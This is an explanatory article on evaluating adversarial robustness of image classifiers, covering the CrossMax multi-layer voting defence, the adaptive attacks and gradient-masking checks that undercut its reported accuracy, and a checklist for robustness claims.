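A detector fitted on ordinary images may also flag harmless images of a kind it wasn't fitted on. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, Yun and colleagues measured these rates on altered but unattacked images:

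| Change | Original threshold | Threshold reset on similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

The threshold keeps the average false-positive rate at or below the chosen rate, but this is guaranteed only if future images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. If the distribution changes, resetting the threshold restores the rate, provided that someone has noticed the change and collected suitable images. A threshold high enough to accept most pixelated images will also let more attacks through, an effect these results don't measure because they cover only false alarms.

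### Letting the layers vote

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's voting defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", first copies the image at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels and enlarges the smaller copies to full size. It adds random noise and slightly changes each copy's position, contrast and colour. The network receives all four copies together, as 12 channels instead of the usual three. Linear probes then calculate a set of logits from each of several layers.

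If the defence simply averaged these logits, one layer with very large values could decide the answer. It uses a rule called CrossMax instead, inspired by auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits, so that its preferred class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest remaining score, usually the third. The class with the highest result wins.

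For example, suppose three layers score two classes, an attack has fooled the third layer, and the rule takes the second-highest score:

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 |

The average gives "car", but CrossMax still gives "dog". Step 2 changes nothing here because each class is already some layer's first choice.

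Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They used a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Both results combined three voting networks, whereas a single one reached 53% and 46%. The CIFAR-10 test used 128 images, so its result is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

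### Fooling several layers at once

Most hidden-layer probes stay correct under an attack on the network's output, but that attack isn't optimized to change their answers. Their correct answers show only that this particular perturbation doesn't fool them. A vote among the probes is robust only if no perturbation within the budget can fool enough of them to change the result.

In the small network from the earlier examples, one shift of 0.06 per input fooled only the output, and another fooled only a probe on the hidden layer. Adding (0, +0.11) to the same input, (1.0, 0.9), fools both. The hidden values become 0.99 and 1.02, so their sum of 2.01 crosses the probe's threshold of 2, and the margin becomes −0.09. Fooling either one takes an L-infinity perturbation of just over 0.05, and fooling both takes just over 0.10.

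Different weaknesses can therefore force an attacker to use a larger perturbation without preventing the attack. If k layers have flat boundaries at the same L2 distance and at right angles to one another, crossing all of them takes √k times that distance, or twice the distance for four layers. For an ordinary network, the perturbation budget may easily cover this increase. Yun and colleagues found that perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.2 reduced the accuracy of their undefended ResNet-110 to 6.2%, while a budget of 8/255 allows norms of up to 1.74.

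*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows the same effect with two separate ImageNet networks. On three example images, a standard attack with a budget of 4/255 fooled neither network, but an attack designed for the pair fooled both within the same budget. Because the examples were selected, they show that joint attacks can succeed where standard ones fail, but not how often this happens.

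### The re-evaluation

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the voting defence with attacks designed for it. This is a different team from the one that measured neuron sensitivity. The networks behind the highest claims weren't public, so they trained new ones with the defence's official code and made the attack stronger in stages:

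| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD crafted on a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result with a second adaptive attack included | 10.9% | 13.6% |

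The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from crafting images on a version without CrossMax and then testing them on the real defence. CrossMax takes each class's final score from one layer, adjusted by a few maxima, so its gradient contains little information about the other layers. The selected layer can also change between steps. With a simple average, every layer contributes to the gradient.

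Fort and Lakshminarayanan had argued that CrossMax wasn't masking gradients. On a CIFAR-100 version with light adversarial training, replacing the third step with an average lowered robust accuracy from 57.8% to 39.1%, a smaller drop than they would have expected from masking. But the averaged version could still mask gradients through its random noise. In a more direct test for masking, images crafted on the averaged version also fooled the original.

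The re-evaluation used 100 test images, so the final figures are uncertain by six or seven percentage points, far less than the drops in accuracy. These figures apply to the retrained networks and not directly to the three-network combinations behind the original claims. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers of a ResNet152. This suggests that the retrained networks may understate what the design can do, but it is not evidence for the original 48%.

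### Signs that the first attack was too weak

Zhang and colleagues found two signs of gradient masking before they built their attack. The first was the shape of the loss, which they plotted over a flat slice through the space of images, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other at right angles to it. The surface was full of sharp spikes, so the slope at one point gave little information about where the loss would be high a short distance away. Holding the random changes fixed made the surface much smoother, although a significant local minimum remained. Averaging over many random draws also produced a more stable shape, with small spikes left.

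The second sign came from a unit test proposed by Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. It checks whether an attack can find an adversarial example that is certain to exist:

1. Keep the network's feature layers and remove its final classifier.
2. Around a test image, sample some points well inside the perturbation budget and others on its edge.
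3. Train a new two-class output layer that separates the two groups perfectly. Every point on the edge is now an adversarial example for the original image.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network, and compare its success with that of random guessing.

An attack that fails this test is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images, and the attacks originally used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences fell short. The attack originally used to evaluate the voting defence succeeded on only 60%.

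In one of the 11 cases, the attack succeeded on only 4% of the modified networks because the evaluation code let the normalisation layers change during the attack. Fixing this and using more attack steps raised the success rate to 100% and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the attack must find a planted example that the detector does not flag. The detector may rarely flag anything in this artificial task, so an attack could pass without accounting for it. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find a planted example that the detector does flag. For one published detector, the original attack scored 26% on the regular version and 63% on the inverted one. A detector-aware attack scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

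A sound evaluation must pass this test, but a flawed one can pass too. One evaluation passed because its attack was sound, but it had given the attack the network's predicted labels instead of the correct ones. On images that the network had already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this error because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly.

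Attacks on the voting defence often produced recognisable changes in images, as they do on many adversarially trained networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that networks with this property will be robust. Zhang and colleagues' results are a counterexample, since the attacks still produced recognisable changes in some images but robust accuracy was low.

### An error in the evaluators' own attack

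The first version of the re-evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but its attack broke the perturbation limit. The attack ran in rounds, and each round applied the limit to changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. When Fort repeated the procedure, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. Twenty rounds could in principle have reached 160/255. Zhang and colleagues describe the actual perturbations as ten times too large, and an example Fort published reached 83/255.

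They acknowledged the error and replaced the results. Their corrected PGD attack saves its finished images, which a separate program then tests on the original defence. The 11% and 14% figures come from this evaluation.

Fort also questions whether every success within the budget should count as an error by the network. At a lecture, he showed two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience agreed with the network that the altered image of a house showed a road and that the altered image of a sea showed a mountain. If a perturbation changes what an image shows, the result is not an adversarial example. Two small images and a restricted choice of answers can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues also found that some of their successful perturbations had no recognisable meaning.

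### A checklist for robustness claims

The early steps can save work later, because a test that leaves out part of the defence can't support the claim, no matter how long it runs.

1. **Write down the exact claim.** Include the network, dataset, norm, perturbation budget and number of test images. For a detector, add the false-positive rate and whether a flagged image counts as a success.
2. **List everything that affects the answer.** This includes resizing, random noise, probes, the voting rule and any detector. If the attack targeted only the output of the undefended network, treat the defence as untested.
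3. **Test the attack on planted examples.** If it misses more than 5% of them, improve the attack before interpreting its failures. For a detector, require both versions of the test.
4. **Look for gradient masking.** Plot the loss with the random parts active, fixed and averaged. Check that the attack succeeds when the budget is unlimited, and that images crafted on a simplified version of the defence don't work better than those crafted on the defence itself.
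5. **Use several adaptive attacks.** Increase the number of steps and random draws until accuracy stops falling, and count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.
6. **Check the finished images separately.** Measure each one against its original, confirm that its pixel values are valid, and score it against the correct label. Have people classify a sample without a shortened list of answers.
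7. **Measure the cost in ordinary use.** Report accuracy on unaltered images and false alarms after harmless changes. If someone resets the detector's threshold, measure its detection of attacks again.
8. **Compare with simpler defences.** Test the same network without the hidden-layer defence, and an adversarially trained network, under the same budget. For a detector, include random flagging at the same rate.
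9. **Treat the lowest accuracy as an upper limit.** A valid adversarial example counts whatever the quality of the attack that found it. In Zimmermann and colleagues' study, four attacks that broke published defences still failed the unit test, so even stronger attacks may exist.
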